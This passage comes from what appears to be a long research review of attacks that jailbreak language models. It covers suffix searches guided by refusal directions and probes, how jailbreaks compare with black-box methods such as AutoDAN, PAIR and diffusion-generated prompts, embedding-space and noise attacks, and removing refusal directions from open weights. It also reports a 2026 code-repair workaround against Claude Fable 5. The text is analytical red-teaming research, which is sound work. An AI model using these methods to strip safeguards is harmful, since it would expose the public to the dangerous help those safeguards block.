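Thomas Winninger tried dropping the agreeable opening altogether in *Exploring the use of Mechanistic Interpretability to Craft Adversarial Attacks*, a course project published under the pen name Le magicien quantique (2024). He instead searched for suffixes that moved the activations of Qwen 1.8B away from the refusal direction. The search lowered their cosine similarity with that direction from 0.48 to almost exactly zero and then slightly below, but the model still refused. Padding the request with meaningless filler also lowered the similarity without getting an answer, so low similarity alone was not enough to make the model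 comply.

This is surprising at first because Arditi and colleagues stopped refusals by removing the same kind of direction, but they removed it throughout the model, whereas the suffix search measured it at one layer. A later experiment on a small Llama model suggests why that difference matters. A search that changed the harmfulness reading at only one point failed every time because later layers restored it.

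That experiment comes from Winninger, Addad and Kapusta (2025), in *Using Mechanistic Interpretability to Craft Adversarial Attacks against Large Language Models*, who tried again with several kinds of signal on four models of up to about 3 billion parameters. This time the attack worked:

| Model | No attack | GCG | Guided by refusal direction | Guided by harmfulness probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
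| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 12% | 85% | 95% | 91% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0% | 6% | 53% | 88% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0% | 0% | 40% | 80% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0% | 53% | 54% | 84% |

Winninger and colleagues' headline figure of 80–95% uses whichever signal worked better on each model. The refusal direction did much worse than the probe on three of the four models, and on Gemma it did no better than GCG. They found this odd because the probe and the refusal direction were nearly parallel, and they suspect a poor choice of score for the refusal direction.

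The guided searches were also much faster. Finding a jailbreak with the probe took between a few seconds and four minutes, plus about 15 minutes to train the probes once for each model. A single GCG attempt took between 35 minutes and nearly two hours. The attacks also differed in other ways, including suffix length, so the signal may not explain the whole gap. On the other hand, the GCG success rate for Gemma counts the best of ten attempts, and a single attempt succeeded only 20% of the time.

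### When lowering the signal isn't enough

A search can lower the harmfulness reading without getting an answer to the request. Winninger and colleagues report that Llama answered nearly all their requests about bombs with recipes for cakes with an "explosion" of flavours. For the yoga question, the equivalent would be a suffix that stops the refusal and keeps the probe from detecting anything harmful, but gets the model to talk about yogurt instead of giving yoga tips.

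The score also didn't reliably predict which suffix would work. In one short run, 92 of 160 candidate suffixes succeeded, but the one with the best score failed, and the one the judge rated highest had a noticeably worse score. The signal may still have led the search to a region with many working suffixes.

Winninger's blog post on *Subspace Rerouting* describes another version of the attack, which targets attention heads that seem to support refusal, and a control that targets randomly chosen heads. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, targeting almost any head in the late layers produced jailbreaks, but in Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, the attack worked only on heads that separate tests had linked to refusal.

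Almost any disturbance seems to break Qwen, so the high success rates on that model are weak evidence that the internal signal matters. The results for the other two models are better evidence, although the attention version was much less successful on them than the probe version. Winninger describes these experiments as limited and warns that the approach may not work on larger models. The tests only covered models up to 3 billion parameters because they ran on a personal computer.

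The suffixes rarely transferred. Winninger and colleagues tried them on every other model in the set, and in half of the 12 pairings no suffix worked. The highest success rate was 33%, on the Qwen model that already answered 12% of harmful requests without any attack. Huang and colleagues got much better transfer by adding a refusal penalty to the usual goal of making the model begin its reply agreeably. Keeping that goal may have helped, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

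### A cheaper way to score prompts

*Refusal Before Decoding* describes an attack that uses a probe mainly to save computation. Like AutoDAN, it starts from a hand-written jailbreak template and repeatedly varies the wording. It runs each variant through part of the model and ranks the variants by using the probe to estimate whether each belongs with requests that models refuse. It then runs the best-ranked variants through the whole model, and a judge reads the replies. The search stops when the judge finds a successful one.

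The researchers compared this with their own version of ordinary AutoDAN on 100 harmful requests, giving both attacks the same limits. They tried eight probes on each of two small models and six on a 27-billion-parameter model. On Llama 3.2 3B, ordinary AutoDAN succeeded on every request and the guided attacks on 92–100%. On Qwen3Guard 4B, ordinary AutoDAN succeeded on 87% and the guided attacks on 82–96%. The fastest probes cut the search time per round by at least half.

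On Qwen 3.6 27B, ordinary AutoDAN succeeded on 89% of requests. The two best guided attacks each succeeded on 82%, with 60–72% less search time per round. The gap of seven requests in 100 could easily be due to chance. The choice of probe mattered much more on this model, where the worst guided attack succeeded on only 28% of requests.

"Search time" here covers creating and ranking the variants but leaves out writing and judging full replies. The total time for an attack is

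$$T = R\,(t_{\text{search}} + t_{\text{reply}})$$

where $R$ is the number of rounds. A saving in $t_{\text{search}}$ matters little if $t_{\text{reply}}$ is large or if the search needs more rounds. The averages for the 27B model, with one of the two best probes, show both effects:

| | Ordinary AutoDAN | Guided by the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Search time per round | 17.4 s | 4.8 s |
| Remaining time per round | 26.8 s | 27.6 s |
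| Rounds per request | 19.6 | 23.3 |
| Total time per request | 868 s | 754 s |

Cutting one part of the work by 72% reduced the total time by 13%, but attack times varied so much between requests that this difference isn't statistically significant. On Llama 3.2 3B, searching took about 0.7 of the 5.5 seconds in each round, and every guided attack took longer in total, on average, than ordinary AutoDAN.

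The success rates seem fairly reliable, because a person who didn't know the judge's verdicts agreed with 98 of 100. However, the researchers cut the replies short and told the judge to count an incomplete reply as a success if it was heading towards harmful information. The rates therefore measure how often the model began to help, and some of the full answers might have been useless.

### Reversing the signal

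If the probe's signal is what makes the guided attack work, selecting the prompts that the probe likes least should ruin it. The researchers tested this by reversing the ranking, so that the search kept the variants that the probe considered most likely to meet a refusal. The ranges below cover the different probes:

| Model | Template alone | Ordinary AutoDAN | Guided away from refusal | Guided towards refusal |
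|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 34% | 100% | 92–100% | 90–99% |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 4% | 87% | 82–96% | 89–92% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 0% | 89% | 28–82% | Not reported |

On the two small models, the reversed attacks still succeeded 89–99% of the time. With one probe on Llama, the attack succeeded more often when reversed (99%) than when not (92%). The researchers conclude that replacing words with synonyms and repeatedly trying new variants account for much of the success on these models.

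That conclusion fits the first column of the table. The template alone worked on only 4% of requests to Qwen3Guard, so the search clearly helped, but it helped about as much when it went against the probe's scores as when it followed them. If a reversed score works as well as the usual one, the usual score in ordinary AutoDAN may not contribute much on these models either.

Persistence alone can produce high success rates, because small chances add up over many attempts. If reversing the signal halved each variant's independent chance of working from 2% to 1%, the success rate after 50 variants would fall from 64% to 39%. After 300 variants, it would fall only from 99.8% to 95%, which would look much like the result for Llama. The reversed test therefore shows that the small models can be jailbroken without a helpful signal, but it can't rule out that the signal makes the search somewhat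 faster. The Qwen3Guard result is stronger evidence against such an effect, because ordinary AutoDAN's success rate wasn't already near the maximum there and reversing the signal still made no clear difference.

The probes' training may help explain the result. The probes learned to separate harmful requests from ordinary instructions, and the best were over 99% accurate. But all the variants in one search contain the same harmful request, so the probe has to rank different wordings of it, and its accuracy score doesn't measure how well it does this. The labels also didn't depend on whether the target model refused, so the probes may be closer to detecting harmfulness than refusal. Some jailbreaks, such as persona prompts, can work while the harmfulness signal stays strong, so raising that signal wouldn't necessarily bring refusals back.

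Results from the 27B model offer some evidence that the signal matters more when a model is harder to jailbreak. Attacks guided by two of the probes succeeded only 28–32% of the time, compared with 73–82% for the other four. If any ranking would do, the weak probes should have worked as well as the others. The researchers take this to mean that the refusal signal must be developed enough, where the probe reads it, to guide a search.

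A probe's accuracy didn't reliably predict how well the attack would work. Attacks guided by a linear probe with 99.5% accuracy succeeded 73% of the time, while those guided by one with 96.7% accuracy succeeded 82% of the time. The paper reports the reversed test only for the small models, though it would be most informative on this one, where the choice of probe makes a visible difference. Choosing variants at random would also be a useful comparison, since it would show how well the search does without any signal.

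### Transfer between the three models

The researchers also took the prompts made on each model and tried them on the other two. The results were mixed:

| Made on | Tried on | Template alone | Ordinary AutoDAN | Guided attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3Guard 4B | 4% | 34% | 17–49% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 3.6 27B | 0% | 15% | 7–30% |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | Llama 3.2 3B | 34% | 61% | 41–81% |
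| Qwen3Guard 4B | Qwen 3.6 27B | 0% | 15% | 10–38% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | Llama 3.2 3B | 34% | 66% | 32–74% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | Qwen3Guard 4B | 4% | 27% | 4–50% |

Of the 44 guided attacks, 21 transferred better than ordinary AutoDAN. The best guided attack beat ordinary AutoDAN in every row, but each row compares six or eight guided attacks with a single ordinary one, so the best of them would often win even if the signal made no difference.

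Prompts made on Qwen3Guard beat ordinary AutoDAN in 12 of 16 comparisons, but prompts made on Llama did so in only 4 of 16. No single choice of probe was best throughout. The probes that gave the best transfer from Llama were at the same depth as those that gave the worst transfer from the 27B model. The researchers suggest that signals from intermediate layers are less specific to one model, which fits the results from the two Qwen models but not those from Llama.

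### Changing one part at a time

Attacks from different papers usually differ in several ways, which makes it hard to tell how much the internal signal contributes. *TROPT* (2026) compares eight proposed improvements to suffix searches in a more controlled way. Each changes a single part of the same basic search, and the paper tests the resulting suffixes on 100 new instructions. Adding a term for the refusal direction raised the median result only slightly, and adding one for attention lowered it slightly. The paper concludes that changes of this kind bring "no consistent gain".

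This seems to contradict Huang and colleagues, who found that a refusal penalty alone helped GCG on Llama 3 by far more than chance could explain. But they tested each suffix on the request it was made for, while *TROPT* tested suffixes on new requests. Huang and colleagues also tuned the penalty's strength for Llama 3, which accounted for a few more points. The form of the signal also mattered, since a version that used sparse autoencoder features instead of the refusal direction was consistently weaker.

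The large gains in these studies were mostly on models where the unguided search rarely worked. GCG succeeded on 2% of requests to Llama 3 8B and on 0–6% of requests to the two Llama 3.2 models that Winninger and colleagues attacked. Where ordinary AutoDAN already succeeded nearly every time, adding a signal helped little. But a weak baseline doesn't guarantee a large gain. On Llama 3.2 1B, where the probe-guided search reached 88%, Ball and colleagues' reward for moving away from the refusal direction hardly helped. Their test was much harder, though, because it averaged every suffix over many requests instead of finding one suffix for one request.

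In *TROPT*'s comparison, starting the search from a human-written jailbreak helped far more than using either internal signal, even though it requires no knowledge of refusal. It more than doubled the median success rate, but the results varied much more from run to run.

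## How should the attacker's gain be measured against black-box jailbreaking?

Researchers have mostly compared guided attacks with the same kind of search without the internal signal. This comparison measures what the signal adds to the search, but an attacker can use any method, including black-box methods. Attacker uplift is therefore the gain over the best method available without the finding.

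### Two measures of uplift

A finding can give an attacker more successes for the same cost, or the same successes for a lower cost. Let $S_m(B)$ be the share of requests on which method $m$ succeeds within a budget $B$, and $C_m(s)$ the cost at which it reaches a success rate $s$. For a guided attack $g$, the two gains are

$$\Delta_{\text{success}}(B) = S_g(B) - \max_m S_m(B), \qquad \Delta_{\text{cost}}(s) = \min_m C_m(s) - C_g(s)$$

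where $m$ covers every method that doesn't use the finding.

The two measures can give different results. If both attacks eventually succeed on nearly every request, the first gain is close to zero at a large budget, even if the guided attack uses much less of that budget to succeed.

### A worked example

Suppose an attacker needs 3,000 units of effort to study a model before a guided attack will work on it. After that, each jailbreak takes 40 units, compared with 100 for the best black-box attack, so the attacker saves 60 units each time.

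| Requests | Black-box attack | Guided attack |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 3,400 |
| 50 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 200 | 20,000 | 11,000 |

The guided attack breaks even after 50 requests (3,000 divided by 60). If someone publishes a black-box attack that takes 50 units per request, the saving falls to 10 units per request and the attacker needs 300 requests to break even. If the new attack takes 40 units or less, studying the model never produces a net saving.

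Setup can take much less time in real studies. Winninger and colleagues trained their probes in less time than a single GCG attempt took, so their attack saved time over GCG even on the first request. It might not save time that early compared with a fast black-box attack.

Imperfect transfer shrinks the gain further. Suppose the target is a closed model, so the attacker prepares each jailbreak on an open model for 40 units and falls back on the 100-unit black-box attack whenever it doesn't transfer. If a share $t$ of the jailbreaks transfers, the saving per request is $100t - 40$:

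| Share that transfers | Saving per request | Requests needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60 | 50 |
| 70% | 30 | 100 |
| 50% | 10 | 300 |
| 40% | 0 | Never |

Measured transfer rates are often below 40%. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) tested GCG suffixes from one open model on another, Qwen3 8B, and the success rate levelled off at about 15% even with more computation on the first model. When repeated attempts are counted, the suffixes that Luo and Han tested succeeded on 97% of requests to Llama 2, 13% to GPT-4o and 2% to Claude Sonnet 4.

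An attacker with a universal suffix spends the 40 units once and reuses the text. At 15% transfer, the attacker saves about 15 per request and breaks even after roughly 200 requests. So a low transfer rate rules out a gain from jailbreaks made one at a time, but a suffix that works on many requests can still produce one.

### Why default GCG is a poor baseline

According to a critique on ICLR Blogposts, researchers still use the original GCG to evaluate robustness, rather than its slightly improved successors. It's a convenient reference point, but an expensive attack. Ehghaghi and colleagues measured how much computation three attacks needed before they had succeeded on half of a set of 200 harmful requests. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the results were:

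| Attack | Computation to reach 50% (trillions of operations) | Success after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 400 | 73% |
| PAIR (a second language model rewrites the prompt) | 39 | 97% |
| Hand-written templates | 23 | 94% |

Even if an internal signal made GCG ten times cheaper, the improved attack would still cost slightly more than PAIR and nearly twice as much as the templates. A paper that compared it only with the original GCG would miss this and report a striking result. The table understates GCG's eventual success rate because ten rounds is far fewer than it normally gets, but the cost comparison holds because GCG reached 50% within those rounds.

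The strongest rival also varies between models, so a researcher who picks one in advance can easily pick the wrong one. When Ehghaghi and colleagues compared Qwen3 4B with a version that had extra safety training, PAIR's success rate was lower on the retrained version (75% versus 98%), but GCG's was higher (67% versus 36%). They attribute this to the training, which used adversarial prompts in natural language and so didn't prepare the model for GCG's gibberish.

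Naming a well-known attack as the baseline isn't enough either, because the way researchers run it can make it weak. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 black-box attacks on five models, with up to 100 queries per request. AutoDAN, which several guided attacks use as their baseline, had an average success rate of 27.7%, the second lowest of the 11. The version of AutoDAN in *Refusal Before Decoding* did far better, with different models, starting prompts and limits.

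### What a fair study has to control

| Control | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Equal cost, including the cost of studying the model | Extra attempts or computation pass for a better method |
| A reversed or random signal | The signal gets credit for a search that would have worked anyway |
| A strong black-box rival | The gain exists only over an outdated attack |
| Current models | The attack relies on weaknesses that newer models don't have |
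| A judge that checks whether the answer is useful | Evasive or empty replies count as successes |

Among the studies of guided attacks covered so far, *Refusal Before Decoding* comes closest to measuring the gain over black-box jailbreaking. It compared attacks under equal limits and tested a reversed signal, but it didn't include a black-box attack from a different family.

Attacks are hard to compare at equal effort because they use different resources. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolbox for robustness research, tracks the number of passes through the model, elapsed time and arithmetic operations, and measures each separately for finding the attack and for sampling replies. He and colleagues count queries to the target model, partly because companies limit how many a user can send and may suspend accounts that send harmful ones.

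Which attack succeeds more often can depend on the query budget. On Llama 3.1 8B, He and colleagues found that TAP, which uses a language model to search for better prompts, led after five queries with a success rate of 60.5%. Best-of-N, which tries many random variations of a prompt, had 43.5%. After 100 queries, Best-of-N was ahead, 96.0% to 91.5%.

A fair study should report both the number of queries to the target and the computation used. The query count alone could overstate the gain from a guided attack, since the attacker completes most of the work on an open model beforehand. Needing fewer queries is still a real advantage that a measure of computation could hide, because someone who needs two queries to a closed model is harder to catch than someone who needs a hundred. *Jailbreaking the Matrix* (2026), which presents an attack that changes activations, includes the extra internal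 passes in its computation per success. However, its detailed comparison under defences uses Llama 2 7B, a model from 2023.

The method of judging success can change the conclusion as much as the attack budget can. In *LASH*, Nafi, Suya and colleagues (2026) combined the outputs of several black-box attacks and tested the combined attack on 100 requests to each of six models. It succeeded 84.5% of the time when any reply without a refusal phrase counted as a success, and 74.5% when a language model also had to rate the reply as fulfilling the request. The best competing attack, TAP, reached 40.7% by the stricter measure.

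On GPT-5.4 nano, the newest of the six, LASH and a rival, AutoDAN-Turbo, both scored 50% when replies were checked only for refusal phrases. By the stricter measure LASH scored 31% and AutoDAN-Turbo 12%, so a study using only the phrase list would have found no difference. Nafi and colleagues used GPT-4o mini both to guide LASH's search and to judge the final replies, which may have biased the stricter measure towards prompts suited to that judge.

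With LASH, an attacker can apparently move a model into the internal state useful for a jailbreak by watching only its replies. Nafi and colleagues trained probes on two Llama models to predict whether an attack would succeed, and LASH's prompts generally scored higher than its rivals'. This comparison is partly circular, since LASH succeeded more often. But they also copied activations from successful LASH runs into runs where the starting prompts had failed, and the model's internal state moved towards the successful one.

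### How strong black-box attacks are

Lüdke and colleagues generated jailbreaks with a diffusion language model, a type of model that doesn't have to write text from left to right. In *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (2025), they report that the prompts needed no access to the target while the program was writing them. They tried 100 prompts from each attack on each of 100 harmful requests to GPT-5, set to its minimum amount of reasoning:

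| Attack | Requests with at least one success |
|---|---|
| Diffusion model | 53% |
| Best-of-N | 13% |
| GCG, transferred from Llama 3 8B | 4% |
| PGD, another gradient-based search, also transferred | 1% |

If every request were equally hard, a 53% success rate after 100 attempts would mean that a single prompt worked less than 1% of the time. The attack is strong because generating another prompt takes so little compute. Lüdke and colleagues' efficiency comparison leaves out the compute used to run the target, which favours an attack that sends many prompts.

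None of the four attacks used a refusal direction, so the study doesn't directly compare black-box methods with methods based on internal findings. It does show how much a guided suffix would have to improve. Huang and colleagues' refusal penalty raised GCG's transfer to GPT-4o elevenfold. The same increase on GPT-5 would take GCG from 4% to 44%, which is still below the diffusion model's rate.

*Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey, calls the diffusion attack a baseline that is "now nearly free" and concludes that anyone proposing a new diffusion-based attack has to show what it adds. The same standard makes sense for attacks built on internal signals, which take more work to develop.

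The gap between 53% and 13% overstates the diffusion model's lead, because Best-of-N turned out to be a weak rival on GPT-5. He and colleagues tested newer closed models with at most 20 queries per request, again on 100 requests. ReCode is their own attack, which combines existing black-box techniques:

| Target | ReCode | Best earlier attack tested | Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85% | 50% | 7% |
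| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80% | 54% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46% | 43% | 12% |

These figures come from a different judge and from models set to reason as much as possible, so they aren't strictly comparable with the diffusion results. Still, an attack that predates the diffusion study reached 50% on the same model with a fifth of the queries. ReCode averaged about seven queries per request on GPT-5, and only replies with the top score on a five-point scale counted as successes.

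ReCode has a small lead on Claude, where removing one of its components raised its success rate from 46% to 57%. The researchers suggest that Claude identifies that component as a typical jailbreak. Results on older models can also mislead. A set of eight hand-written templates averaged 90.7% success across the five models in He and colleagues' main comparison, but only 33% on GPT-5 and 11% on each of the other two closed models.

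*Beyond the Prompt* (2026) reports even higher success rates for a black-box attack on models that can call external software tools. The attack averaged 98–99.7% on two sets of requests across six models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. If that result holds up, a guided attack could add almost no successes on those models and could help only by being more efficient.

*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) calls a jailbreak universal if it succeeds on more than 75% of requests in at least one area of misuse. Its testers found many universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none for the best-defended models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. For those two, they can give only a minimum cost for finding one by black-box methods, so the amount an attacker could save by knowing how the models refuse is also uncertain.

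Individual requests can succeed even when no universal jailbreak has been found. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) counted an attempt as successful only if at least four of five judges ruled the reply harmful. A single persuasive message, with no search or feedback, succeeded in 0.42% of attempts on Fable 5, 3.00% on Opus 4.8 and 7.63% on the later Fable 5.1. These rates are per attempt, so they can't be compared with the per-request rates in the other studies.

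Tests of attacks guided by knowledge of a model's internals would be most informative on open models that resist black-box attacks. *aiXamine* (2026) scores how well models resist PAIR, a common black-box attack. Two open Qwen 3.5 models scored 98 and 99, compared with 96 for Claude 4.5, 75 for GPT-5 and 20 for Gemini 3. PAIR almost always fails on the Qwen models, and researchers can read their activations, so a large gain from internal knowledge would be easy to see. Researchers would also have to run stronger black-box attacks, because PAIR is no longer among the best.

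### The Claude Fable 5 workaround

The most consequential jailbreak report of 2026 seems to have involved no search. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, and gave a small number of trusted partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. On 12 June the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

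Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that day, says the government's letter gave no details of its concern. The company had heard only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially meant asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the episode to a report by Amazon researchers, whose prompts had led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

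Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the unpublished report after Anthropic asked for her opinion. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic wasn't paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that Fable 5 refused to review code for security problems but agreed to repair it. The researchers then turned the output by hand into scripts that tested the repairs. Moussouris doesn't consider this a bypass, because people who defend software need this kind of help.

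Her test scripts and Anthropic's exploit demonstration may be the same thing described in two ways, since one way to test a fix is to try the attack it should stop. Neither account mentions activations, weights or an automated search. As far as anyone has reported, the researchers needed only ordinary language and some skill with software.

The evidence is one-sided, however, because it comes from Anthropic, which wanted its models back on sale, and from an expert Anthropic approached. The government's reaction also isn't strong evidence that the workaround was dangerous. Dozens of security experts signed an open letter against the controls, and CyberScoop quotes Senator Warner questioning whether "objective national security concerns" were behind them.

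Anthropic's main argument also concerns uplift, but it uses a different baseline, which is what other models can do. The company tested whether they could match what Fable 5 had done. Three less capable models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including the older Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration. Similarly, someone who wants yoga tips gains nothing by jailbreaking the model that refuses to give them if other chatbots will.

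This test is stricter than any in the studies above, which measure whether a reply fulfils the request but not whether the attacker could have got the same help elsewhere. Anthropic has proposed making it the first of four criteria for rating a jailbreak's severity, in a scheme it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The other three are how many tasks the jailbreak works for, how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily someone could obtain it. A jailbreak that required reading a model's activations would probably score low on ease of obtaining it until someone published it in a usable form.

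Anthropic responded to the workaround by training a new classifier, which checks requests and replies. Anthropic reports that it blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before. Because such a classifier is separate from the model, an attacker couldn't get past it just by suppressing the model's refusal signal.

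## What can an attacker who holds the weights do that a prompt cannot?

Someone who downloads a model and runs it on their own hardware can leave out a separate classifier like the one Anthropic added. They can also give the model inputs that no text would produce, change its activations as it runs, or retrain it.

### Tokens and vectors

A model uses a table to convert each token of a prompt into a list of numbers, called the token's embedding. The residual stream starts from these numbers. The table has a fixed number of entries, often more than 100,000 in current models, and someone typing a prompt can only choose among them. In an embedding-space attack, the attacker skips the table and supplies the numbers directly.

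Suppose each embedding had two numbers, the table held only three tokens, at (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4), and the yoga-refusing model gave yoga tips whenever the vector after the question was within one unit of (1.5, 1.5). The nearest token, at (0, 0), is about 2.1 units away, so no token works, but an attacker who can supply any vector can use (1.5, 1.5).

In general, if $L$ is the score that the search tries to lower, $\mathcal{V}$ the set of embeddings in the table and $d$ the number of numbers in each, then

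$$\min_{\mathbf{e}_1,\dots,\mathbf{e}_k \in \mathbb{R}^d} L(\mathbf{e}_1,\dots,\mathbf{e}_k) \;\le\; \min_{\mathbf{e}_1,\dots,\mathbf{e}_k \in \mathcal{V}} L(\mathbf{e}_1,\dots,\mathbf{e}_k)$$

because every choice of tokens is also a choice of vectors. The best embedding-space attack therefore scores at least as well as the best suffix of the same length. It is also easier to find. The gradient predicts the effect of a small move well, and an embedding-space search can make small moves. GCG has to jump from one token to another, where the prediction is less reliable, so it tests many candidates.

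A chatbot accepts text, and no text produces the vector (1.5, 1.5). Rounding that vector to the nearest token gives (0, 0), where the model refuses. The attacker therefore needs control of the running model. Gupta and colleagues found that vectors made for one model mostly fail on others.

### The first embedding-space attacks on open models

Researchers had paid little attention to embedding-space attacks on chat models because they wanted attacks that would transfer to closed models. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, argued that this overlooked a real threat, since someone spreading disinformation or running fake accounts can use an open model. Their attack made Llama 2 7B begin an agreeable reply to every harmful request in a standard set. It needed about nine passes through the model on average, orders of magnitude fewer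 than searches over tokens. Some replies then got stuck repeating one phrase.

In the follow-up *Soft Prompt Threats* (2024), Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues fitted a separate attack to each request on four open models and succeeded at least 99.4% of the time. They counted a request as a success if any version of the attack worked during the search. On Llama 2, counting only the first version that produced the agreeable opening lowered the rate from 100% to 68.5%.

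They also compared the attack with fine-tuning, which can remove refusals by training the model on harmful examples. For this, they made one set of vectors from a quarter of the requests and tested it on the rest. Fine-tuning succeeded on 88.8% of those after 50 rounds. The vectors matched that after 30 rounds and reached 93.6% after 90, using less memory and no examples of harmful answers.

This comparison has weaknesses. The embedding-space attack ran for more rounds, and the main measure of success was the absence of refusal phrases. Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't check whether the answers were correct.

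Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, made a broader comparison and got a different result. They tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open models of up to 8 billion parameters, searching for good settings for each attack on each model. They scored replies from 0 to 1 for how fully and specifically they answered harmful requests, and excluded any setting that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by more than a tenth. The embedding-space attack had a comparatively mild effect on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The strongest attack, fine-tuning on jailbreak-style prompts, averaged 0.84.

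The limit on lost knowledge matters because a damaged model can look more dangerous than it is. When Hossain and colleagues dropped the limit, fine-tuning Qwen3 8B for maximum harmfulness cut its knowledge score from 59% to 18%. Embedding-space attacks take little compute, but they don't seem to be the strongest option for someone who can also train the model.

### Recovering what a model was meant to forget

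Unlearning is further training that tries to make a model forget something, such as how to make a weapon. Schwinn and colleagues tested it on a safer subject, using a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. They asked 55 questions about the books:

| Model and method | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Original model, one attempt | 34.5% |
| Unlearned model, one attempt | 3.6% |
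| Unlearned model, 100 random samples | 27.8% |
| Unlearned model, best embedding-space attack | 30.9% |
| Unlearned model, attack and sampling combined | 38.2% |

In the last three rows, a question counts as answered if any of many replies contained the right keyword, but the original model got only one attempt. The attack's apparent recovery of nearly everything may therefore be overstated. Sampling without access to the vectors recovered almost as much as the attack.

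The 30.9% also includes answers the researchers read from the model's intermediate layers, which a chatbot user can't see. With only the final layer, the best attack reached 25.5%, slightly below sampling. So an attacker might be able to recover most of this knowledge through an ordinary text interface that allows enough attempts.

In a second test, the researchers taught Llama 2 invented facts and then made it unlearn them. Word overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from under 0.3 with ordinary prompts to about 0.5 with the attack. This is better evidence that some of the information remained after unlearning, because the model can't have learned invented facts anywhere else. But an answer can share half its words with the correct one and still get the fact wrong.

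### Random noise

None of these embedding-space attacks uses a refusal direction. If knowing about refusal helps someone who holds the weights, an attack based on it should beat one that ignores it. Dubey, Chatziafratis and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLMs via Random Embedding Perturbations*, tested about the simplest possible alternative, which adds random noise to the prompt's vectors and tries again if the model refuses. They used 100 harmful requests and six models. Two of the models answered nearly everything without an attack, which leaves four informative ones. With up to 20 attempts per request, the success rates were:

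| Model | No attack | Optimised vectors | Refusal direction removed | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8% | 58% | 92% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 13% | 95% | 94% | 93% |
| Phi-4-mini | 16% | 75% | 96% | 100% |
| GLM-4 9B | 56% | 88% | 93% | 100% |

Dubey and colleagues report 100% for Qwen as well, but some requests took up to 160 attempts. Asking Llama the plain question 20 times worked for only 8% of requests, so repetition alone doesn't explain the results. But repetition favours the noise attack, because each attempt uses new noise, while the other attacks make the same change every time.

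Noise also has less of an advantage over removing the refusal direction than the results suggest. The requests that only noise got through included ones for a treatment plan for AIDS and a program that recommends stocks, and it is hard to say what would count as a harmful answer to either. Finding the refusal direction took much longer than getting a first success with noise, but after that the two attacks took similar time per request. An attacker with many requests would therefore save little time by using noise.

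It isn't clear why noise works. One plausible reason is that safety training uses only the vectors of real tokens, so refusal may be unreliable on other vectors. An attacker who holds the weights of a small model can apparently do about as well with noise as with an attack designed from knowledge of refusal.

### Removing one direction or several

Arditi and colleagues compared their permanent edit, which removes the refusal direction from the weights, with other jailbreaks on 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard test set. They ran the edited models both with and without the default system prompt:

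| Model | No attack | Edited, with system prompt | Edited, without system prompt | GCG, with system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 22.6% | 79.9% | 34.5% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.5% | 6.9% | 61.0% | 28.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0% | 4.4% | 62.9% | 36.0% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% | 79.5% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% | 83.5% |

An attacker who has the weights chooses the system prompt, so the column without it is the relevant one. But that column doesn't establish that the edit beats GCG on Llama 2, because GCG was tested with the system prompt.

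Llama 2's system prompt contains explicit safety guidelines. The prompt's large effect fits Wang and colleagues' finding that removing a model's safety direction doesn't stop it from refusing when instructed to. But further tests by Arditi and colleagues suggest that the prompt's wording doesn't fully explain the effect, and that the two model families may respond differently to system prompts in general.

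Piras, Mura and colleagues (2025), in *SOM Directions are Better than One*, removed several closely related directions at once. Instead of averaging all harmful requests together, they computed separate directions for different clusters of harmful requests, and a program searched for the most effective combination. They used the same 159 requests and kept each model's default system prompt. Their adaptive prompt attack combines a fixed template with a suffix fitted to each request. These are five of the eight models they tested:

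| Model | One direction removed | Several removed | GCG | Adaptive prompt attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 59% | 33% | 58% |
| Llama 3 8B | 15% | 88% | 2% | 91% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39% | 96% | 5% | 94% |
| Qwen 14B | 75% | 92% | 82% | 83% |
| Mistral 7B, hardened against jailbreaks | 5% | 26% | 1% | 2% |

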